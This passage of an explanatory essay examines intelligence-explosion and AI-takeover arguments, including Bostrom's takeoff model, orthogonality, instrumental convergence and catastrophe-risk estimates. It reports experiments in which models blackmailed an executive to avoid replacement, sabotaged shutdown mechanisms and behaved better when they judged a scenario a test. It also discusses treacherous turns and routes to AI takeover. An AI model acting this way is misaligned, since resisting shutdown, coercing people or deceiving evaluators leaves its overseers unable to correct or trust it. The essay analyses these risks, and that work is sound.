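Bloom's own figures provide a test of the objection. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law produced about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. The chip industry had to hire more people to do that extra research, whereas in an automated laboratory better AI would do it.

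The table applies the 14% to ten doublings of AI capability, the first of which takes a year. The table is only an illustration, because AI research may get harder at a different rate.

| Research output | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 40 months | 20 years |
| Doubles whenever capability doubles | 2 days | 2.3 years |
| Doubles, but a tenth of the work cannot go faster | 4 months | 4.1 years |
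| Rises by the same amount with each doubling | 4 months | 4.4 years |

If research output doubles each time capability doubles, an explosion occurs even though each doubling is harder than the last. Output would only have to rise by more than 14% each time capability doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a general condition of this kind, in which an explosion follows if and only if the returns to research exceed a threshold. So an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, depending on how much harder they get.

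Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and about the weak link between resources and results hold up much better under this test. The table's last two rows represent them. In both rows, the doublings get faster until the sixth or seventh, then slow down.

It isn't clear which row is closest to the truth. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but they may not do twice as much useful research. One reader of the announcement objected that identical copies share the same blind spots. A reply defending the draft gave the example of a talented engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava could retrain and take on different problems, whereas a company that hires more and more people has to settle for less able ones. The reader answered that a firm staffed by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". A few copies would surely help, but a million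 might well help much less than a million times as much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that good estimates of the returns to frontier AI research are hard to obtain.

Experiment time is a likely bottleneck. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who differ only in how well they choose which idea to test. A perfect chooser needed about 9 units of time to finish when tests were quick, and about 900 when each test took a hundred times longer. This follows almost directly from the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test. That assumption is fair for a drug trial but less so for AI research, where a clever researcher can often design a smaller experiment, though large training runs still take time and many chips. People are also a bottleneck for now.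 Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

Even with these limits, the ten doublings in the table take about four years instead of twenty. This is much less than the sustained growth Thorstad attacks, and his case against that growth remains strong. But a burst of this size might be dangerous if a system could overpower people without being as far above them as they are above mice. Chalmers did not estimate how much capability that would take. Thorstad argues that those who expect a catastrophe without an explosion still have to show that such a system could cause one.

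## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the argument from goals

An intelligence explosion would not harm anyone by itself, so Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) needs two arguments, one about how quickly a machine might outgrow human control and one about what it would then try to do.

### The takeoff formula

Bostrom models takeoff with a single equation:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

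Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so when it is high, a lot of work produces only a small gain. In *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) describes the equation as true by definition. The important question is how the two quantities change as the system improves.

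In an invented example, a system starts at human-level intelligence, counted as 1, and every ten units of effort raise its intelligence by 1. A team of researchers supplying ten units of effort a year therefore improves it by one unit a year. If the system also works on itself, adding ten units of effort a year for each unit of intelligence it has, it contributes as much as the team at the start and more afterwards. Bostrom calls the point beyond which the system contributes more than the team the crossover.

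| Years | Team alone | System helps, recalcitrance constant | System helps, recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 14 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 39 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 296 | 7.4 |

With constant recalcitrance, growth is roughly exponential and intelligence eventually doubles about every eight months. That is very fast, but the doublings do not speed up, so it is not an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Such an explosion would require recalcitrance to fall or the system's effort to grow faster than its intelligence. If recalcitrance halved whenever intelligence doubled, intelligence in the model would become infinite in a little over eight months.

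The last column follows a suggestion by Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. If easy improvements come first, recalcitrance may rise along with intelligence, and growth then becomes linear. Benthall complains that Bostrom never mentions this possibility. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom expects diminishing returns from drugs, public health and eventually brain emulation. But he expects AI to stay fairly easy to improve over the range that matters. He argues that a project could buy more chips, or that a machine that had learned to read could absorb the whole internet.

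A commenter on Grace's summary asked why a machine would reach human level without having read the internet first. Later developments support this objection. Developers trained language models on vast amounts of online text long before the models could do useful research, so the gain from reading came early.

Benthall also argues that a machine cannot improve its predictions very much by rewriting itself. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until they reach the limit of its hardware. Any further improvement has to come from new data or new hardware. This shows that a computer cut off from both would reach a limit, but not that the limit is low, and a computer with access to money and the internet could obtain both. Benthall describes the paper as a refutation in its subtitle, but concedes that the argument is not decisive.

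Bostrom distinguishes a fast takeoff (minutes to days) from a moderate one (months or years) and a slow one (decades or centuries), and thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely. Grace finds the case for this weak, because interest in a project can grow a great deal without the project coming near the crossover. In her example, if Google made searching 10% faster, employees who spend 0.5% of their working time on searches would save 0.05% of it, which would hardly speed up Google's next improvement. AI that writes code and runs experiments saves AI researchers far more time than that, so the example fits the AI industry less well now than it did in 2014.

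### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom next argues that if a takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is a year behind, the first project will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. The result would be a singleton, his term for a single power that no rival can effectively oppose. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, who cannot negotiate with people.

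The jump this requires depends on where the project starts. Readers of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the next instalment of the reading group, discussed a team with a $1 billion budget. Paul Christiano calculated that if the team's productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. Another reader answered that an AI could steal wealth or take control of armies instead of outproducing everyone. Christiano thought AI was better suited to productive work than to war, and expected others to seize a successful company's assets by force before it could seize anyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

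The required jump also shrinks as AI companies grow. A company that starts with $100 billion needs to grow only a hundredfold to reach the size that the smaller team would reach by growing 10,000-fold.

The same readers argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Disease and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards, so better weapons do not explain their success. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines robots fighting the whole of humanity, though the AI would then depend for some time on people who could turn against it.

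### What a superintelligence would want

The second half of Bostrom's argument rests on two claims that he and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already published. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named and defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else.

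Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent can use this skill to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He argues that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily give up counting sand as pointless. His argument draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but it doesn't need Hume to be right. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and Bostrom worries about superb planners with strange goals.

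The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had called these tendencies "drives" and argued that advanced systems would have them unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom found the word misleading. People do not have a drive to fill in their tax returns, he remarks, but most of them find it useful to do so whatever else they want from life. His own list has five entries:

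- **Self-preservation.** A machine that still exists next year can work towards its goal next year.
- **Goal-content integrity.** If somebody changes the machine's final goal, it will stop working towards the present one, so it has a reason to resist the change.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning usually leads to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** Better tools achieve more with the same materials.
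- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

A modest goal does not necessarily remove the incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It can never be certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep acquiring resources to check again, as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it values. He also describes cases where an agent has less reason to seek intelligence or resources. An agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own, and a sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to live on. Powerful rivals could also make expansion not worth the effort.

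### The argument as a whole

Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the book's main conclusion as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible *default* outcome" of an intelligence explosion. With the steps written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People may well build a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence.
2. Such a machine could become superintelligent too quickly for rivals or governments to respond.
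3. The first superintelligence would then have a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Its intelligence would not guarantee that it had good goals, and its builders do not know how to give it the goals they intend.
5. Almost any other goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from interfering.
6. People live on some of those resources, and they might interfere.
7. Testing would not reliably expose the danger beforehand.
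8. So, unless somebody solves the problem of control, the likely result is an existential catastrophe.

The intelligence explosion matters mainly in the second and third steps. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) begin their version of the argument with the difficulty of specifying goals. They use the explosion later to explain why people could not correct mistakes in those goals.

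Bostrom's reason for the seventh step is the "treacherous turn". In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, he describes years in which smarter driverless cars crash less often, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system, which behaves well because it is still too weak to do otherwise. Bostrom adds that a system might deliberately malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they trust a successor with similar goals.

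A system could make this turn without having planned it from the start. Like Yudkowsky's machine trained on smiles, a system meant to make its sponsor happy might behave well until it discovered that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Bostrom adds that a system that had the idea too early would have a reason to hide it.

### Does the argument use two senses of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligence may be possible and that intelligence can serve any goal, but deny that the two claims can be combined. They argue that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in two senses. His claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds, including reflecting on their goals and sometimes changing them on ethical grounds. His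 claim that intelligence can serve any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching a given goal. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider its goal, while one with only instrumental intelligence may be no more dangerous than a Go program, which beats every human player but can do nothing except play Go.

The best reply comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021). In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, he agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but asks what standard it would use. A machine whose goal is to produce paperclips will judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, and will usually keep the old one. It might change its goal under threat. In Häggström's example, the machine agrees, for the sake of paperclips, to take up nature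 conservation, because a more powerful AI promises to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does and to destroy every paperclip it finds if it refuses.

This reply shows that a machine could understand ethics without caring about it. To act outside a game such as Go, a dangerous machine would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan in many settings. These are still means to an end, so it would not need a second kind of intelligence. Häggström leaves some doubt about moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of anyone's goals, because such facts might motivate whoever understood them. Bostrom had answered in 2012 that a machine could plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

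Häggström's reply is weaker for a machine that has no single clear goal. People revise their aims partly because those aims conflict, and a system trained on human writing and then on many kinds of task may have aims that conflict just as much. Reflection could then change its behaviour, for better or worse.

### Possible designs and chosen designs

Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, has objected that even if most possible superintelligent designs are dangerous, it doesn't follow that the designs people choose will be. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's appeal to the range of possible minds. Most ways of assembling an airliner's parts would produce something that cannot fly, but engineers do not assemble aircraft at random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly argues that advocates defend orthogonality only as a possibility, then use it as if it showed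 that hostile AI was likely.

This is correct as a criticism of orthogonality alone. Bostrom says the thesis concerns what is possible, and he lists the designers' competence as one way to predict a machine's goals. But he also argues that simple goals, such as calculating pi, are easier to build in than human values. That was a reasonable guess when people expected programmers to write goals by hand. Developers now shape models largely through examples and rewards, and a language model learns a great deal about human values in the process, so simplicity is no longer a good reason to expect a machine whose goal is to calculate pi.

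A better reply to Garfinkel is that developers select for good behaviour in training, which does not show whether the model has the right goal. Developers cannot yet read a model's goals with anything like the confidence aircraft engineers get from inspecting a wing and testing it to destruction, and a treacherous turn would make developers' tests misleading. The fourth premise therefore depends on how well training methods work, which orthogonality does not settle.

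### How much does instrumental convergence prove?

In his definition, Bostrom reasons that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. But a means can be useful without being worth the trouble. Most people could achieve more of their aims with a billion dollars, yet few rob banks to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's inference, asking which choices an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to favour. Such an agent was somewhat more likely to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open. Gallow found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results support a prediction of catastrophe only weakly. David Thorstad has raised separate doubts about mathematical theorems that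 supposedly show that AI agents will seek power.

One reply to Gallow is that nobody will give a machine random desires. Companies want systems that complete long and difficult projects, and money, computing power and continued operation help with those projects. That makes some convergence more likely than it is in Gallow's model. But companies also want systems that obey the law and stop when told to, and a goal with such limits built in gives a system much less reason to seize anything. The fifth premise is therefore most convincing for a system with an ambitious, open-ended goal, few competing values and little risk from opposition. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that risk, which is one reason the speed of takeoff matters so much to Bostrom's argument.

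### How the book was received

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called *Superintelligence* a "dense meditation" and noted with some surprise that it had become a New York Times bestseller. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) considered it by far the best work on the subject yet and thought it had demolished the idea that people could safely ignore the risk. Brundage also reported that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had praised the book. Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, of which $1.5 million went towards a centre led by Bostrom. Burden and colleagues describe the attention to the book, together with the success of deep learning, as a rallying cry for researchers and funders.

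Brundage was less persuaded by the intelligence explosion and found few concrete policy proposals. He quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that growing complexity might stall AI research, leaving machines as clever as people with quicker access to knowledge. By 2023, despite his earlier doubt about the explosion, Bengio was writing about catastrophic risks from AI.

Other computer scientists remained unconvinced. Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which comes close to denying the orthogonality thesis. Swoboda and colleagues observe that critics have made such points mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, and that hardly any scholarly papers besides Müller and Cannon's argue against Bostrom systematically. The shortage of published objections is weak evidence that philosophers agree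 with him, since many may have worked on other topics.

### What present AI models do

Bostrom had no advanced AI systems to observe. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested 16 models from several companies and published the results as *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, a model in charge of a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the model's assigned goal, the blackmail almost disappeared. They had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the 96% figure is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

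Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions not to. In some versions of the test a model did so in up to 97% of runs, but the rate varied widely with the wording and placement of the instructions.

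Both results fit a weak form of instrumental convergence. The models protected themselves when it helped with a task, though nobody had asked them to. They may also have been imitating stories about AI, or resolving contradictory instructions badly. Changing a few sentences could alter their behavior, which is hard to reconcile with the single, stable final goal of Bostrom's examples. The models had nothing like a decisive strategic advantage, and the experiments do not test whether an AI could get one.

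The Anthropic study bears more directly on the treacherous turn. In a variant that told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was not. The model may have treated the supposed test as a game with an obvious right answer, rather than hiding a plan. Either way, a developer who saw only the runs in which it recognised a test would have thought it much safer than it was.

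## Estimates that rank AI against other risks

Bostrom did not estimate the probability of the catastrophe he warned of in *Superintelligence*. Others have published estimates, and most published rankings now place AI above nuclear war, engineered disease and asteroids. Nearly all of these estimates cover disaster from AI however it comes about, so it is unclear how much of the estimated risk comes from an intelligence explosion.

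### Three rankings

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an informal questionnaire to attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Toby Ord, of the same institute, published estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The table shows group medians, except in Ord's row, which shows his own estimates.

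| Estimate | Respondents | Outcome | Time span | AI | Engineered disease | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Conference participants | Human extinction | By 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts on each risk | Human extinction | By 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
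| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

AI has the highest figure in every row, although in 2008 it tied with nanotechnology weapons, which are not in the table. Ord's figure for AI is 100,000 times his figure for asteroids and comets, which is one in a million. His row is not quite comparable with the others because it gives the chance of an existential catastrophe, which need not kill anyone.

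The ranking also depends on the size of the disaster. In 2008 the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a million people by 2100 was 10%, well below nuclear war (30%) and natural pandemics (60%). The estimate for nuclear war fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction, while the estimate for AI was 5% for both. Participants presumably thought that some people would survive a nuclear war, but that an AI able to kill a billion people could kill everyone. The superforecasters of 2022 likewise thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, at about 4% against 2%, but AI more likely to cause extinction. AI's place at the top therefore depends heavily on the last step of the argument, from great capability to the death of everyone.

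Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to take their results too seriously. For instance, they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Ord thought each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. He started from a roughly even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within a century. His total of one in ten therefore implies about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, an estimate that rests on his reading of arguments like Bostrom's.

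### Superforecasters against experts

Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues designed the 2022 tournament to test whether argument would bring people's forecasts closer together. They recruited 89 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other risks. Over about four months, participants made forecasts alone, worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive.

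Ordinary prizes for accuracy do not work for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody could collect a prize for a correct one. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that events would settle within a few years. On the distant questions, they asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and they also rewarded well-written explanations. Predicting other people's answers gives participants a reason to think hard, but it rewards them for knowing what others believe, even if everyone shares the same mistake.

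The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion hardly changed either estimate. In 2023 the institute held another discussion, between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, compared with 0.12% for the sceptics. The groups differed much less about what would happen by 2030, so the next few years may not resolve their disagreement.

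Individuals also disagree widely, which medians don't show. In the 2022 tournament, the 5th-percentile estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about one in a million, and the 95th-percentile estimate was 37%.

Small probabilities are hard to judge. In a companion survey, the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they saw examples of rare events and answered as "one in so many", a 750,000-fold difference. Experts and trained forecasters may be more consistent, but the result is a good reason not to read much into the difference between, say, 0.4% and 1%.

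### How the forecasters have done so far

By 2025 the institute could check some of the short-range forecasts. In 2022 the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests, though the experts came closer.

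A newer panel also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one batch of the problems soon after the survey closed.

Not all forecasts were too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that the website AI Digest opened to forecasters of all kinds. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

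The superforecasters have since changed their minds about the speed of AI progress. In spring 2026, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate was 2028, while the experts' was 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

These misses don't show that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low. Someone who chose a low figure because they thought advanced AI was a century away should now raise it, but a mathematics contest is little reason to raise it for someone who expected people to keep such systems under control. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the short-range questions and views about extinction, so the scores so far are no reason to prefer one camp's long-range numbers.

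### Carlsmith's multiplication

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had come true, and multiplied these to get his estimate. The argument concerns systems that can plan, understand their situation, and outperform people at work such as science or military strategy. All six steps have to happen by 2070. The other columns show how the total changes when two of his numbers change.

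| Step | Carlsmith | Steps 3 and 5 lower | Steps 3 and 5 higher | Steps 1 and 2 certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
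| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **16%** | **10%** |

Raising steps 3 and 5 from 10% to 70% each increases the total almost fifty-fold, and a reasonable person could defend either figure. The last column is more useful for interpreting news about AI. Rapid progress since 2021 bears mainly on the first two steps, and even certainty about both would only double Carlsmith's total. The remaining steps depend on how well alignment and control work, which coding tests do not measure.

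In 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Setting steps 1 and 2 to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives only 9.9%, so if he was still using the same six steps, he must have raised his probability for at least one of the later ones.

Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own totals. David Thorstad's was 0.00002%, while Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the risk above 77%. Soares also objected to the method, because every added step lowers the product and people tend to judge the later steps without imagining a world in which the earlier ones have come true. A catastrophe might also happen by a route that skips one of the steps, but if the argument omits a necessary seventh step, the total is too high. The method can't fix either problem, but it does let two people identify the step on which they disagree.

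### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her co-authors have published the best-known surveys of AI researchers. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Each time, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The mean in 2023 was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

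The wording mattered here too. In 2022 some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median was 5%. Others estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%, even though the second event is part of the first and so cannot be more likely. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests the harmless explanation that different people answered the two questions and the true median was near the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to give round numbers, so a small change in the sample can double the median.

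The 2023 forecasts of timing contain a larger inconsistency. Some respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, who were asked a similar question about every occupation, put the date at 2116.

Grace and her colleagues also asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. They described the broad version, in which technology in general speeds up tenfold once AI does nearly all research and development. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% said the chance was about even, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. AI Impacts reports that the median answer in 2022 was an "about even chance". In 2023, slightly more than half of the respondents thought the chance was at least even.

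This is not the same as a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the argument assumes AI is already doing nearly all the research. It also doesn't show what the respondents thought would follow. The median respondent in 2022 gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within thirty years of reaching human level, which is compatible with a takeoff lasting decades. Since nobody asked how likely extinction would be if the explosion happened, these surveys can't show how much of the 5% depends on it.

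AI researchers can take extinction risk seriously without making it their main worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked researchers, in an open question, what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, though more mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. This need not conflict with Grace's results, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misuse that is already happening.

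The newest survey suggests that unease has spread. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers might hold this policy view because they worry about extinction, cyberattacks or lost jobs, so the result isn't comparable with Grace's 5%. Its weight also depends on how many researchers received the questions and how many replied.

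People outside the AI industry have also given substantial estimates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of security experts, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. Ten million deaths would count as a global catastrophe but fall far short of extinction.

### Who answers, and what they can know

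Humanity's long survival limits how high the extinction risk from natural causes can plausibly be. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping it out in each century, the odds of surviving that long would be about one in 500 million, and even at 0.1% they would be only about 14%. The combined risk from asteroids, volcanoes and natural disease is therefore probably well under 1% per century, regardless of expert opinion. AI systems of the kind Carlsmith describes did not exist in any of those centuries, so humanity's survival so far puts no such limit on the risk from AI.

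The estimates therefore rest on judgement, and the people who gave them are not a random sample. Participants in the 2008 survey had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger.

Estimates tend to be higher among people who work on the problem. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a median estimate of 30%, among 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk in 2021, for a future drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Fifty-nine attendees of a 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Common Dreams, put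 the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, but called the risk from present models low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

These people know the systems and the arguments well, but most of them chose their work because they already thought the danger was real. Both facts would produce high estimates, and we can't tell from the estimates how much each contributes.

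Grace's surveys were meant to reach ordinary AI researchers as well. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 people invited in 2023. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined after reading the questions because many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared an AI apocalypse. If many sceptics did the same, the published median is too high.

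AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, citing efforts to limit this kind of bias and a response rate of 15%, compared with 4% for the survey behind Responsible AI UK's 3% figure. That rate is respectable for a survey of busy people, but it leaves the views of most invitees unknown. Half of those who answered gave extinction or a comparable disempowerment a probability of 5% or more. Among everyone invited, the share could in principle be anything from about 8% to 93%, depending on what the other 85% think. Neither extreme is plausible, but Dietterich's refusal shows that at least some people stayed away because of the subject.

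AI experts don't always know the arguments about AI's dangers. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps people become worried when they learn the arguments, or perhaps worried people look for them.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of putting Grace's 2023 question to AI models. Across the 241 models analysed, the typical answer was about 10%, twice the human median. The models learned from human writing, including the surveys and a great deal of argument about them, so their answers are far from independent.

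### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that critics who complain of thin evidence are applying the wrong standard. The worse a possible disaster is, he says, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to present harms.

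Price compares the harm of a false alarm with the harm of missing a real danger. An emergency room sends many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is so much worse than doing a needless test. A criminal court accepts the opposite error and lets some guilty people go. Wrongly dismissing an existential risk might mean losing everything, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it. He suggests commercial aviation's accident rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one accident per 10 million flights.

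By that standard, the disagreement between forecasters hardly matters. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times Price's limit, and even Thorstad's estimate of one in 5 million is twice the limit.

Price also discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers at the agency thought one in 100 more realistic. Two shuttles were lost in the programme's 135 missions. The case illustrates why organisations should listen to experts whose warnings are unwelcome, but the engineers who warned about the seals had designed the part and had data on how it behaved in the cold. Price concedes that AI researchers are less directly connected to a technology that does not yet exist.

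His argument succeeds against anyone who wants to drop the subject, but it doesn't help rank risks, because nearly everything on Ord's list, including asteroids, exceeds one in 10 million. It also doesn't show how much to give up for safety, since false alarms do harm too. Suppose that a precaution would eliminate the risk from AI, and that we count only the 8 billion people now alive. If the precaution caused 100 deaths, perhaps by drawing money away from hospitals, it would be worthwhile at any risk above one in 80 million, which Thorstad's estimate exceeds. If it caused a million deaths by delaying new medicines, the risk would have to exceed one in 8,000. Of the two estimates, only the superforecasters' is high enough to justify that precaution.

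## Arguments for AI catastrophe that need no intelligence explosion

None of Carlsmith's six steps requires an intelligence explosion, so someone who agrees with Thorstad that runaway growth is unlikely can still think an AI catastrophe is possible. Several authors have described how one might happen without a sudden takeoff.

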